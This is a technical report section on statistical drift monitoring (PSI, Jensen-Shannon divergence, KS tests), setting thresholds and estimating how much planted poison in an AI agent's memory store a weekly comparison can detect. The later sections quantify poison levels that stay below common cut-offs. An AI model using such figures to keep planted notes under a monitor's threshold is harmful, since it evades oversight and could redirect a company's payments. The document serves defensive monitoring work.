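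Quantile bins can be very narrow where many values lie close together, so a tiny shift may push many of them across a bin edge. A user on the Databricks Community forum asked why PSI reached about 2.2 for a metric that had moved by only about 0.01. The reply attributed this to the bin edges and said the effect is worse for metrics that cluster near 0 or 1. Scores from graders that use a 0-to-1 scale often cluster this way, so the team should round them or widen the bins before trusting a sudden jump in PSI.

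Whichever rule the team picks, it should set the bin edges on the reference sample and keep them fixed. rapidstats, a Python library, does this, whereas a teaching example from Codefinity sets ten equal-width bins on the two samples combined, so the edges depend on each week's notes. If ordinary notes have up to 500 words and one new note has 10,000, each bin is about 1,000 words wide. All the ordinary notes then fall into the first bin, and the bin counts don't show any change in their lengths.

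### Empty bins

PSI is infinite when a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* compared 1,000 values from a normal distribution with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from the same distribution or a shifted copy. When the software chose the bins, only 4 of 1,800 simulations gave a usable PSI, because all the rest had at least one empty bin. Using four wide bins removed most of the problem, though small samples with large shifts still often left a bin empty.

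Programs usually avoid the infinity with a small constant, and the choice of constant can decide the result. Suppose a new kind of tool call makes up 1% of the current window and never occurred in the reference sample. By default, rapidstats replaces a share of zero with 0.0001, so the new category adds (0.01 − 0.0001) × ln 100 = 0.046 to PSI. Codefinity's code adds 0.00000001 to every share, and the same category adds 0.138. Making the constant ten times smaller again would add another 0.023. A smaller constant treats a new category as more surprising, but few teams choose the constant with that in mind.

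The unstable population indicator ties the constant to the amount of data. With N for the total number of items in both samples, it is

UPI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) ln[(cᵢ + 1/N) / (rᵢ + 1/N)].

With 10,000 reference items and 1,000 current ones, the new category contributes 0.047 to the PSI. This is easier to defend than an arbitrary constant, since a category's absence from a large sample is better evidence that it is rare. For an agent's tool calls, every new category is also worth reporting separately, because an operator would want to know about the first call to a payments tool regardless of its effect on the PSI.

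### The Jensen-Shannon divergence

The JS divergence avoids empty bins by comparing each sample with their average. Let mᵢ = (rᵢ + cᵢ)/2 be the midpoint of the two shares. Then

JS = ½ KL(r‖m) + ½ KL(c‖m).

For a score of 1, the midpoint is 0.02 and the term is ½ [0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.02)] = 0.0026. Adding the terms for all scores gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.0039. *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection* (2012) traces the measure to work by Burbea and Rao in 1982 and by Lin in 1991.

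JS stays finite when a bin is empty in one sample, because the midpoint is above zero whenever either sample has something in the bin. If rᵢ is 0, then mᵢ is cᵢ/2, and the ratio cᵢ/mᵢ is exactly 2. The new tool category with 1% of the calls therefore adds ½ × 0.01 × ln 2 = 0.0035, and nobody has to choose a constant. NannyML relies on this when it computes JS for new values outside the range of the reference sample, which it puts in an extra bin with a reference share of zero.

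JS cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. A share is never more than twice the midpoint, so no logarithm in the formula exceeds ln 2. Each of the two KL divergences is an average of these logarithms, and JS is the average of the two divergences. JS reaches the limit when the samples have no bin in common. Because of this limit, JS does not distinguish very strong drift from extreme drift, as NannyML notes. This hardly matters for slow poisoning, which produces values near zero.

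### Divergence or distance, and which logarithm

Programs report Jensen-Shannon results differently, which causes a good deal of confusion. Some return the divergence and others return its square root, the distance. Some use natural logarithms and others use base 2, which divides the divergence by ln 2 and so raises its maximum to 1. The next table shows the four resulting versions. Its third column compares a sample that lies entirely in one of two bins with a sample split equally between them.

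| Version | Largest possible value | (1, 0) against (0.5, 0.5) | Grader scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, natural logarithm | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.0039 |
| Divergence, base 2 | 1 | 0.311 | 0.0056 |
| Distance, natural logarithm | 0.833 | 0.465 | 0.062 |
| Distance, base 2 | 1 | 0.558 | 0.075 |

The four figures for the grader scores describe the same data, but the largest is about 19 times the smallest. A threshold copied from one tool to another can therefore trigger an alarm every week or fail to trigger one at all.

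SciPy returns the Jensen-Shannon distance. Its documentation refers to another function for the default logarithm base, but one of its examples gives the distance between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) as 0.4645, which is the natural-logarithm value. Frouros, a Python library for drift detection, sorts its data into ten bins and passes them to SciPy's function, so it also returns the natural-logarithm distance by default. NannyML's *Univariate Drift Detection* also describes a distance and gives its range as 0 to 1, which suggests base 2.

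R packages tend to return the divergence. The philentropy package uses base 2 by default, according to its help page, which Quantargo's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence* reproduces. The dlookr package uses natural logarithms, according to its help page *jsd*. The D programming language's standard library uses base 2, according to *std.numeric.jensenShannonDivergence*. Google Cloud's *ModelMonitoringStatsDataPoint.TypedValue.DistributionDataValue* specifies the JS divergence for numerical features but doesn't name the base.

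The labels "distance" and "divergence" are not always reliable. A user complained on GitHub that a package's "distance" was really the divergence, and *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* describes SciPy's function as the divergence, although SciPy's own page calls it the distance. The team can check which version a function computes by calling it once on (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), since each of the four versions gives a different result.

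The square root of JS is also a metric, which means it obeys the triangle inequality. The distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that the square root of JS has this property and that JS itself does not. For example, (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The JS divergence between the two ends is 0.693, but the divergences from each end to the midpoint add up to only 0.432. After taking square roots, the distance between the ends is 0.833, and the distances to the midpoint add up to 0.929.

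The choice between JS divergence and JS distance matters when change is gradual. Suppose the mix of notes shifts by the same small amount in the same direction each week for ten weeks. JS divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so the divergence between the start and the end is about 100 times that of a single week. The ten weekly divergences add up to only about a tenth of that. JS distance grows roughly in proportion to the shift, so the ten weekly distances add up to about the distance between the start and the end.

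### Why PSI is about eight times the JS divergence

For the grader scores, PSI divided by the JS divergence in natural logarithms is 8.3. A short calculation shows why the ratio is close to 8. Let the current share be cᵢ = rᵢ + δᵢ, where each δᵢ is small compared with rᵢ and the δᵢ sum to zero. For small x, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. A PSI term is δᵢ ln(1 + δᵢ/rᵢ), which is about δᵢ²/rᵢ, so

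PSI ≈ Σ δᵢ²/rᵢ.

The same expansion shows that the KL divergence between r and a slightly different distribution r + η is about ½ Σ ηᵢ²/rᵢ, because the terms of first order sum to zero. The midpoint lies at half the shift, so ηᵢ is δᵢ/2 and KL(r‖m) is about Σ δᵢ²/(8rᵢ). KL(c‖m) has the same value to this order, and so does the average of the two:

JS ≈ ⅛ Σ δᵢ²/rᵢ ≈ PSI/8.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu derived the same factor and checked it by simulation. They drew 10,000 pairs of samples, each with 500 items in ten bins, from identical distributions. PSI averaged 0.0183 and JS averaged 0.0023, and the ratio stayed near 8 for both small and large values.

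PSI is at least eight times JS, however large the shift. Both statistics have the form Σ rᵢ f(xᵢ), where xᵢ = cᵢ/rᵢ is the factor by which a bin has grown and f is a fixed function. *Bounds on Non-Symmetric Divergence Measures in Terms of Symmetric Divergence Measures* compares measures of this form through the second derivatives of their functions. The second derivative is (x + 1)/x² for PSI and 1/(2x(x + 1)) for JS. The ratio of the JS expression to the PSI one is x/(2(1 + x)²), which has a maximum of ⅛ at x = 1, so the same limit applies to the ratio of the statistics. If a category grows from 0.1% of tool calls to 10% and all the others shrink in proportion, PSI is about 14 times JS.

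With the same bins, PSI and JS rank small shifts in almost the same order, so reporting both adds little information. Sudjianto and Burakov recommend PSI for monitoring because they regard it as more sensitive, but for small shifts most of the apparent difference comes from the statistics' different scales. A PSI of 0.1, the default threshold in Evidently AI's *Customize data drift*, corresponds to a JS divergence of about 0.0125. The corresponding JS distance is about 0.11 with natural logarithms and 0.13 in base 2.

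If PSI and JS disagree about an ordinary week, the team should first check whether the tools use the same bins. If they do, disagreement is most likely when a category is new or was previously very rare, because PSI then depends heavily on the reference share or on the constant that replaces a share of zero. KS can disagree with both because it takes account of the order of the values. If the grader's increases and decreases had alternated along the scale, they would have cancelled in the cumulative curves and D would have been smaller, but PSI and JS would still have counted every change.

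## Setting thresholds and limiting false alarms

For the accounts team, the grader scores had a PSI of 0.032, a JS divergence of 0.0039 and a KS statistic of 0.04. Whether any of these warrants an alarm depends on the threshold. Many teams copy their thresholds from credit scoring. The alternative is to base them on how large each statistic gets when nothing has changed, estimated either from a formula or from past weeks of clean data.

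### The 0.1 and 0.25 rule

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both the name PSI and its usual thresholds to a 1994 introduction to credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for further investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank must rebuild its scorecard. Lewis did not connect these numbers to a particular size of shift or to sampling error. Other versions of the rule are also in use. *Metric Hub*, for example, puts the upper threshold at 0.2.

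Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that people use the rule without reference to how often it raises a false alarm or misses a real change. Both rates depend heavily on the sample size. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, simulated samples of between 1,000 and a million customers from an unchanged population split into ten equal groups, and compared each sample with the known group shares. In a million simulations at each sample size, PSI never reached 0.1.

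A rule that never raises a false alarm may also miss real changes. Du Pisanie and Visagie give the example of one group that shrinks from 10% to 5% of a bank's customers while another grows from 10% to 15%. PSI is then 0.055, so the rule treats the population as stable, even if the bank has a million customers and the change cannot be due to chance.

In small samples, by contrast, PSI can exceed 0.25 when nothing has changed. Potgieter and colleagues estimated how often this happens, again with ten equal groups and known reference shares. PSI exceeded 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 customers, in 0.9% of samples of 100 and in practically no samples of 200.

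Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. The 0.25 threshold flagged it in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. They present this as a failure in large samples, but it is partly expected, since 0.1 is below 0.25 and a larger sample estimates the true value more accurately. The deeper problem is that the rule includes no reason to expect harm to begin at 0.25. A slightly different mix of customers may well be harmless to a bank, but a few planted notes can redirect a company's payments.

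### How large the statistics get by chance

The previous section showed that PSI is approximately Σ δᵢ²/rᵢ for small shifts, where rᵢ is the reference share of bin i and δᵢ is the change in that share. If both samples come from the same distribution, δᵢ is only sampling noise, with variance rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)(1/n + 1/m) for sample sizes n and m. Each δᵢ²/rᵢ therefore averages (1 − rᵢ)(1/n + 1/m), and summing over B bins gives an expected PSI of about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). Because PSI is never negative, noise can only raise it, and the increase is larger with more bins or fewer observations.

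The full null distribution is approximately

PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) χ²(B − 1).

Here χ²(B − 1) is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of B − 1 independent standard normal variables. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, credits this calibration to Yurdakul and his doctoral adviser, Joshua Naranjo. Karasan and Hekimoğlu derived the corresponding result for the JS divergence in natural logarithms, which is one eighth as large:

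JS ≈ ⅛ (1/n + 1/m) χ²(B − 1).

The KS statistic has a different null distribution, which doesn't involve bins. For large samples of continuous data, the p-value is about 2 exp(−2λ²), where λ = D √(nm/(n + m)). Setting the p-value to 0.05 gives λ = 1.358, so the 5% critical value is

D = 1.358 √((n + m)/(nm)).

For a 1% false-alarm rate, the critical value of λ is 1.628 instead of 1.358. In this report's first example, with n = 13,000 and m = 1,000, a KS statistic of 0.048 gives λ = 1.46 and a p-value of 0.028, the same p-value as the mock weeks gave.

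The next table applies these formulas to two samples of equal size, with ten bins for PSI and JS.

| Observations in each sample | 5% critical PSI | 5% critical JS divergence | 5% critical KS | Chance that PSI exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.042 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.021 | 0.14 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.0042 | 0.061 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0034 | 0.00042 | 0.019 | practically zero |
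| 100,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000042 | 0.0061 | practically zero |

A team that investigates every PSI above 0.1 will investigate a false alarm in about one check in three when each sample has 200 observations, but will ignore a PSI almost 300 times the critical value when each has 100,000. Because PSI and JS depend on squared differences, their critical values are inversely proportional to the sample size, while the KS critical value is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

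The false alarm rate also depends on the number of bins. With 200 observations in each sample, PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance about 4% of the time with five bins, 35% with ten and 95% with twenty. The old rule therefore works quite well as a 5% test with five bins and 200 observations per sample, but badly for almost all other combinations of bin count and sample size.

For the accounts team's grader scores, n is 10,000, m is 1,000 and there are ten bins. This makes 1/n + 1/m equal to 0.0011 and the 5% critical PSI 0.0011 × 16.92 = 0.0186. The observed PSI of 0.032 is well above this, with a p-value of about 0.0006. Under Lewis's rule, it would have counted as no change. The JS divergence of 0.0039 also exceeds its critical value of 0.0023. The KS statistic of 0.04 is below its critical value of 0.045, but that value is too high for scores with many ties, so a KS test with a properly simulated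 threshold would be somewhat more sensitive.

Some formulas treat the reference shares as known exactly and use 1/m instead of 1/n + 1/m. This makes little difference when the reference sample is ten times the size of the current window, but it halves the threshold when the two are the same size. Ba calculates that a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time would then raise them about 31.5% of the time with five bins and about 49% with ten.

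### How well the formulas hold up in simulation

Karasan and Hekimoğlu tested the formulas on pairs of samples, each with 200 to 1,000 values, drawn from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In some pairs, both distributions had a mean of 0, so any alarm was false. In others, the second distribution had a mean of 0.25. The table gives their results at the 5% level, including those for the KL divergence.

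| Statistic | False alarms, n = m = 200 | False alarms, n = m = 1,000 | Power, n = m = 200 | Power, n = m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 5.6% | 4.1% | 32.3% | 96.5% |
| KL divergence | 6.1% | 3.7% | 31.8% | 96.5% |
| JS divergence | 4.3% | 3.8% | 27.3% | 96.6% |

JS has slightly less power at 200, but it also raises fewer false alarms. Karasan and Hekimoğlu acknowledge that it may be conservative partly because the formula fits small samples poorly. Since PSI and JS rank small shifts in nearly the same order, most of the difference should disappear if the team sets both thresholds by simulation. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 observations in each sample before relying on the chi-square values. If some bins hold too few observations, they suggest merging bins or using a permutation test, described at the end of this section.

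Their exact figures need some caution. The study is a preprint, and all its data are simulated. In one row of its power table, PSI's power falls from 73% to 67% when the second sample grows from 600 to 800 values, although more data should not reduce power. The average PSI of 0.0183 mentioned earlier is about half the 0.036 that their formula predicts for two samples of 500. It would fit a comparison of one sample of 500 with a known distribution. Their credit-risk application uses a critical PSI of 0.0991, but the formula gives 0.034 for two samples of 1,000.

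Simulations by du Pisanie and Visagie independently support the formula itself. With known reference shares and ten equal groups, they found a 5% critical PSI between 16.9/n and 17.1/n, where n is the sample size. The corresponding chi-square value is 16.92. A team should therefore compute its own critical values rather than copy those in the application tables.

The simulated shift moves every observation, so the power figures don't show how much slow poisoning a team would catch. The next section works that out.

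### Shifts too small to matter

With a threshold based on chance, a large enough sample makes almost any difference significant. For example, if ten bins each hold 10% of the reference sample, and in the new sample five hold 10.18% each and the other five hold 9.82%, PSI is about 0.0003, which is close to the critical value for two samples of 100,000.

du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example for KS. In a development sample of 100,000 bank customers, 50% are men, and in a later sample of the same size, 50.5% are. With the original share treated as known, the p-value is 0.15%. Allowing for sampling error in both samples raises it to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the 5% level. Yet no bank would rebuild a scorecard over half a percentage point.

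They propose an effect size that doesn't depend on the number of customers. For each category, they divide the absolute change in its share by √(rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)), where rᵢ is its reference share. They then average the results, weighted by the reference shares, and suggest a threshold of 0.1. The change in the proportion of men scores 0.01. However, this measure is a poor choice for finding poison, because an attack may affect only a rare category, which gets little weight. Suppose notes about new bank details rise from 1% to 2% of the total while nine other categories of equal size shrink slightly. The effect size is less than 0.005, about a twentieth of the threshold.

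The Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) of Potgieter and colleagues allows for harmless change in another way. The statistic is

PRS = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²/rᵢ,

which is the small-shift approximation to PSI. The main innovation is the hypothesis. An ordinary test asks whether the shares have changed at all, whereas this one asks whether any share has moved by more than a tolerated amount, δ.

If the true shares have moved, m × PRS follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, which is like the ordinary one but shifted towards larger values. The size of the shift depends on the noncentrality λ = m Σ δᵢ²/rᵢ, with δᵢ now the true change in bin i. The procedure assumes the worst case within the tolerance. With an even number of bins, that means half the shares rise by δ and half fall by δ, so that

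λ = m δ² Σ 1/rᵢ.

For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 95th percentile of m × PRS under this λ, divided by m. A traffic-light version of the procedure adds a second, larger tolerance. A result is red if a shift of δ would rarely produce a value that large, green if a shift of the larger size would rarely produce a value that small, and amber otherwise.

With ten equal bins and a tolerance of one percentage point, the red threshold is about 0.033 for a window of 1,000 observations, 0.0145 for 10,000 and 0.011 for 100,000. As the window grows, it levels off near 0.01, while an ordinary significance test's threshold keeps falling towards zero. So harmless shifts below the tolerance stay below the threshold no matter how much data the team collects.

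Potgieter and colleagues set the tolerance δ to a multiple of the smallest standard error among the shares instead of recommending a fixed value, partly because the theory assumes shifts of that order. With their settings, δ halves when the sample quadruples, from 0.94 percentage points for 500 customers in ten groups to 0.47 points for 2,000. For ten equal groups, the red threshold is then about 24.4 divided by the number of customers, which makes it equivalent to an ordinary test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. This avoids the errors of the 0.1 and 0.25 rule. In one of their portfolios of 10,000 customers, a PSI of 0.0139 was green under that rule but red under both the PRS and the chance-based critical values. But this threshold can still flag trivial shifts in large samples, and preventing that requires a δ that stays the same as the sample grows.

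A fixed tolerance can also let slow poisoning go undetected. A contamination fraction of ε cannot move any share by more than ε, so a window that is 1% poison always falls within a tolerance of one percentage point. The accounts team could allow a wide tolerance for features that change with ordinary business, such as note length, and none for the share of notes that redirect a payment.

### Default thresholds in monitoring tools

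Evidently AI's library switches between the two approaches depending on the size of the reference data. With 1,000 or fewer reference observations, it runs significance tests, including the KS test for numerical columns, and reports drift when the p-value is 0.05 or less. With more than 1,000, it measures a distance and reports drift at 0.1 or more. For numerical data, the default is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For categorical data, the default is the JS distance. Users can also select PSI, which has the same default threshold of 0.1.

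Switching to a distance prevents trivial shifts from setting off alarms in large samples. But that choice depends on the size of the reference sample, and the current window may be small. Suppose the accounts team compares 10,000 reference tool calls, spread evenly over ten types, with 100 new ones. By chance alone, the JS distance exceeds 0.1 more than half the time, whichever logarithm base the program uses. With 100,000 calls in both samples, the same threshold would detect only fairly large shifts.

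The KS detector in DataEval uses a p-value threshold of 0.05 at any sample size. By default, it also applies a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are several features.

### Many features and repeated checks

If the accounts team tests 20 independent features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at or below 1% a week, the team would test each feature at 0.05%. This limit holds even if the features are correlated, provided that the individual p-values are right.

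The correction makes real changes harder to detect. At 0.05%, the critical PSI for the grader scores rises from 0.0186 to 0.0326, so the observed PSI of 0.032 would no longer raise an alarm, although its p-value is only 0.0006. A team that monitors 19 uninformative features alongside the grader scores would therefore miss this shift. It can avoid this by monitoring fewer features, or by giving a larger part of the 1% to the features most directly related to the harm.

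The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni when several features move together. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged features that have not really changed. The team sorts its K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k/K times the chosen rate, and flags the first k features. Suppose K is 20, the rate is 1% and the two smallest p-values are 0.0006 and 0.0009. Bonferroni flags neither feature because both p-values exceed 1%/20 = 0.0005, while Benjamini-Hochberg flags both because the second is below 2/20 × 1% = 0.001. Ba's framework includes this procedure for monitoring many features, and DataEval offers it as an option. It suits a search for the features that changed, but if the team investigates each flag separately, some of that work will be wasted.

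Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on an adult income dataset with 14 features. Every daily batch came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a PSI threshold of 0.2, alarms occurred on all 30 days with batches of 50, 29 days with batches of 100, about 12 with 150 and fewer than 2 with 200. For a single feature with well-filled bins, the chance formula predicts alarms on about 35% of days with batches of 50 and 2% with batches of 100. The simulated rates were higher because any of the 14 features could trigger an alarm, and probably also because rare values left some bins nearly empty.

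Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size. The paper also gives the corrected threshold, 0.05/14, as about 0.007 when it is 0.0036.

Repeated checks accumulate false alarms in the same way. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks are independent. A team that switched from weekly checks at 1% to daily ones would need a rate of about 0.14% a day to keep the number of false alarms the same. More frequent checks therefore require a stricter threshold each time, although tests designed for continuous checking, covered in a later section, handle repeated checks more efficiently.

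Weekly checks against one fixed reference sample are not quite independent either. If the reference sample has unusually few low grader scores by chance, every later week will seem to have too many, so false alarms tend to come in runs. Using a reference sample much larger than the current window keeps this effect small.

### Replies from the same session

All the formulas above assume that observations are independent, but an agent's outputs rarely are. If a customer spends a session disputing an invoice, the agent may write 20 replies about the dispute, all with similar scores. Those 20 replies contain less information than 20 replies from different sessions.

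Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. If each session contributes k replies and the correlation between replies in the same session is ρ, chance variation in a share is larger than for independent replies by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 1,000 current replies come from 50 sessions of 20 replies each, ρ is 0.2 and the reference replies have the same structure. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. The 5% critical PSI rises from 0.0186 to about 0.089. If the team keeps using 0.0186, about 94% of clean weeks will set off an alarm. The observed PSI of 0.032, which had a p-value of 0.0006 under independence, has a p-value of about 0.73 after this correction.

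The simplest remedy is to draw one reply at random from each session, though this discards most of the data. The team can also keep all the replies and calibrate the threshold using whole sessions. For memory entries, the relevant group may be a user, a sender or a document, since one long document can produce dozens of similar notes. Correcting for these groups makes it hard to distinguish many planted notes from one sender from the notes of one talkative customer. A separate count of notes from each source would help to find the planted ones.

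Overlap between the samples causes the opposite error. Potgieter and colleagues point out that a development sample and a current one may share data, which is one reason they treat the reference shares as fixed. In the earlier example of the larger agent, the store grew from 50,000 entries to 63,000 in half a year. If the team compares the whole store with the old snapshot, 50,000 entries appear on both sides and cannot differ. For independent entries, the correct multiplier is 1/50,000 − 1/63,000. The standard formula uses 1/50,000 + 1/63,000, which makes the PSI threshold almost nine times too high, so the team could easily overlook a real change. Comparing only the 13,000 new entries with the snapshot avoids the overlap.

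### Calibrating on clean data

Simulation can replace the chi-square formula when bins are sparse or the statistic has no convenient formula. For categories with known reference shares, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a method similar to the mock weeks. The team draws simulated samples according to the reference shares and calculates the drift statistic between each sample and those shares. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the value that 5% of the results exceed. The method also works for KS on tied grader scores, but it assumes independent observations and ignores sampling error in the reference.

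A permutation test accounts for sampling error in both samples. The team pools the reference and current replies, then repeats the following steps perhaps 1,000 times: shuffle the pool, split it into groups of the original sizes and compute the statistic. If nothing has changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real split's)/(1 + the number of shuffles). With 1,000 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.001, so a threshold of 0.0005 would require at least 1,999.

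The team should shuffle whole sessions to account for correlated replies. The mock weeks in the first example have the same weakness as a shuffle of single replies, because drawing notes one at a time breaks up the groups they came in. As a result, the mock weeks differ from one another less than real weeks do. Even shuffling whole sessions leaves out variation that affects an entire week, such as month-end invoices or a public holiday.

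Replaying clean history includes that variation. The team runs the monitor over past weeks with the same features, window size and choice of reference data as in live use, and records the statistic for each week. But even a long history contains few weeks. If weeks are interchangeable, a new clean week has a 1 in N + 1 chance of exceeding the largest of N earlier ones. A year of weekly results therefore supports a false-alarm rate no lower than about 2%, and a rate of 1% requires 99 weeks. With a shorter history, the team could set the threshold by shuffling sessions, then use the replay to check whether that threshold produces far more alarms than expected.

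Thresholds calibrated on one population may not suit another. *KAISEN* (2026), which monitors the fairness of clinical risk models, tested an alarm on three patient cohorts. At one threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and 7 of the 8 missed changes came from another. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold and advises users to fix a target false-alarm rate in advance, calibrate on normal data from their own population, and recalibrate when that population changes. For an agent, a new model version or a new group of customers would be a good reason to do so. The team has to be fairly confident that the calibration weeks were clean, because if someone was already planting notes then, the threshold will allow for that rate of poisoning.

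## How much poison one comparison can detect

The simulations in the last section shifted every observation slightly, but an attacker who plants notes leaves most of the week's notes unchanged and adds a few unusual ones. The resulting change in a drift statistic depends on ε, the poisoned fraction of the window, and on how much the planted notes differ from clean ones on the measured feature.

Most of the calculations use the same example. The accounts team sorts its clean notes by distance from the centroid and divides them into ten bins, each with 10% of the notes. All the planted notes fall in the farthest bin, where they are distributed in the same way as the clean ones.

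### How each statistic responds

If bin i holds a share pᵢ of clean notes and qᵢ of planted ones, its share of the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ differs from pᵢ by ε(qᵢ − pᵢ). In the example, the farthest bin's share grows from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9ε, and the share of each of the other nine shrinks from 0.1 to 0.1(1 − ε).

As shown earlier, D equals ε times the KS distance between clean and planted notes, so D cannot exceed ε. In the example, 90% of clean notes and none of the planted ones lie below the farthest bin, so D is 0.9ε.

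For small shifts, PSI is about Σ δᵢ²/pᵢ, and here δᵢ is ε(qᵢ − pᵢ), so

PSI ≈ ε² χ²(Q, P), where χ²(Q, P) = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ.

The JS divergence is about ⅛ ε² χ²(Q, P), so its square root, the JS distance, is proportional to ε. *On f-Divergences* (2018) proves more generally that for any divergence of the form Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) with a smooth function f, the coefficient of ε² χ²(Q, P) is half the second derivative of f at 1. This coefficient is 1 for PSI and ⅛ for the JS divergence. *Nonparametric likelihood-free inference with Jensen-Shannon divergence for simulator-based models with categorical output* (2022) credits the underlying approximation to Csiszár and Shields.

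In the example, χ²(Q, P) is 0.9²/0.1 + 9 × 0.1²/0.1 = 9, so PSI is about 9ε². The exact value is

PSI = 0.9ε ln[(1 + 9ε)/(1 − ε)].

The next table gives the exact values, ignoring sampling noise and using natural logarithms.

| Poison in the window (ε) | KS statistic D | PSI | JS divergence | JS distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.000009 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
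| 5% | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.0024 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.067 | 0.0083 | 0.091 |
| 20% | 0.180 | 0.225 | 0.0272 | 0.165 |

When ε falls from 10% to 1%, D falls by a factor of ten but PSI falls by a factor of almost eighty. The JS distance is no better than the JS divergence at finding small amounts of poison, because it is the square root of the divergence, and taking a square root does not change which weeks have the largest values. If the team calibrates a threshold for each, both raise an alarm in the same weeks. With 13,000 reference notes and 1,000 new ones, chance alone produces an average JS divergence of about 0.0012, whose square root is 0.035. Adding 1% poison raises that square root only to about 0.036.

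### What the usual cut-offs miss

A team that uses a fixed cut-off can calculate from the exact formulas how much poison the window must contain before the true value of each statistic reaches that cut-off. The table gives these amounts, first for the example and then for poison that lands in a bin that holds only 1% of clean notes.

| Cut-off | Bin with 10% of clean notes | Bin with 1% of clean notes |
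|---|---|---|
| PSI of 0.1 | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| PSI of 0.25 | 21% | 10% |
| JS distance of 0.1 | 11% | 5% |
| JS divergence of 0.1 | 44% | 30% |

In the first case, a team that has large samples and acts on a PSI of 0.1 would take no action even though 100 of every 1,000 notes were planted. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it moves the measured PSI closer to its true value of 0.067.

The last row shows the effect of applying a cut-off meant for the JS distance to the JS divergence, which is an easy mistake to make. Evidently AI's *data drift*, an older page of the company's documentation, names the "Jensen–Shannon divergence" as a default method with a threshold of 0.1, but lists "Jensen-Shannon distance" among the tests a user can select. With base-2 logarithms, the distance reaches 0.1 at about 9% poison and the divergence at about 35%, so a monitor that applied the threshold to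 the divergence would need about four times as much poison to trigger an alarm.

### Sample sizes with calibrated thresholds

A threshold based on chance variation does improve with more data. When the shares have really changed, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows the noncentral chi-square distribution that Potgieter and colleagues use for their own statistic. Its noncentrality is

λ = PSI_true/(1/n + 1/m).

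With ten bins and a 5% false-alarm rate, λ has to be about 15.65 for the test to have 80% power. If both samples have n notes, 1/n + 1/m is 2/n, so the team needs n = 31.3/PSI_true. In the example this is approximately

n ≈ 3.5/ε².

That comes to about 35,000 notes in each sample to detect 1% poison and about 3.5 million to detect 0.1%. Using the exact PSI raises the first figure to about 36,000. The JS divergence requires the same sample sizes because its signal and noise are both an eighth as large as PSI's.

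For KS, the 5% critical value with equal samples is 1.358√(2/n). Suppose the true gap of 0.9ε is exactly that large. The observed gap at the edge of the farthest bin then exceeds the critical value about half the time. In many of the other samples, the observed gap exceeds it somewhere nearby, because sampling noise varies from point to point. A large-sample calculation that treats this noise as a Brownian bridge (a random path that starts and ends at zero) puts the power at about 78%. To reach 80%, the true gap must be about 1.385√(2/n). Setting this equal to 0.9ε gives

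n ≈ 4.7/ε².

KS therefore needs about 47,000 notes per sample to detect 1% poison, but the number depends on where the planted notes lie. It falls to about 33,000 if they are all farther out than every clean note and rises to about 90,000 if they are all at the clean median, where D is only ε/2.

| Poison in the window | PSI or JS, bin with 10% of clean notes | KS, same notes | PSI or JS, bin with 1% of clean notes |
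|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 470 | 470 | under 200 |
| 5% | 1,600 | 1,900 | about 400 |
| 1% | 36,000 | 47,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 million | 4.7 million | 330,000 |

The table shows how many notes each of two equal samples needs for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. The smallest figures in the last column are rough because, at those sample sizes, the rare bin's expected count is below the five that the chi-square approximation needs.

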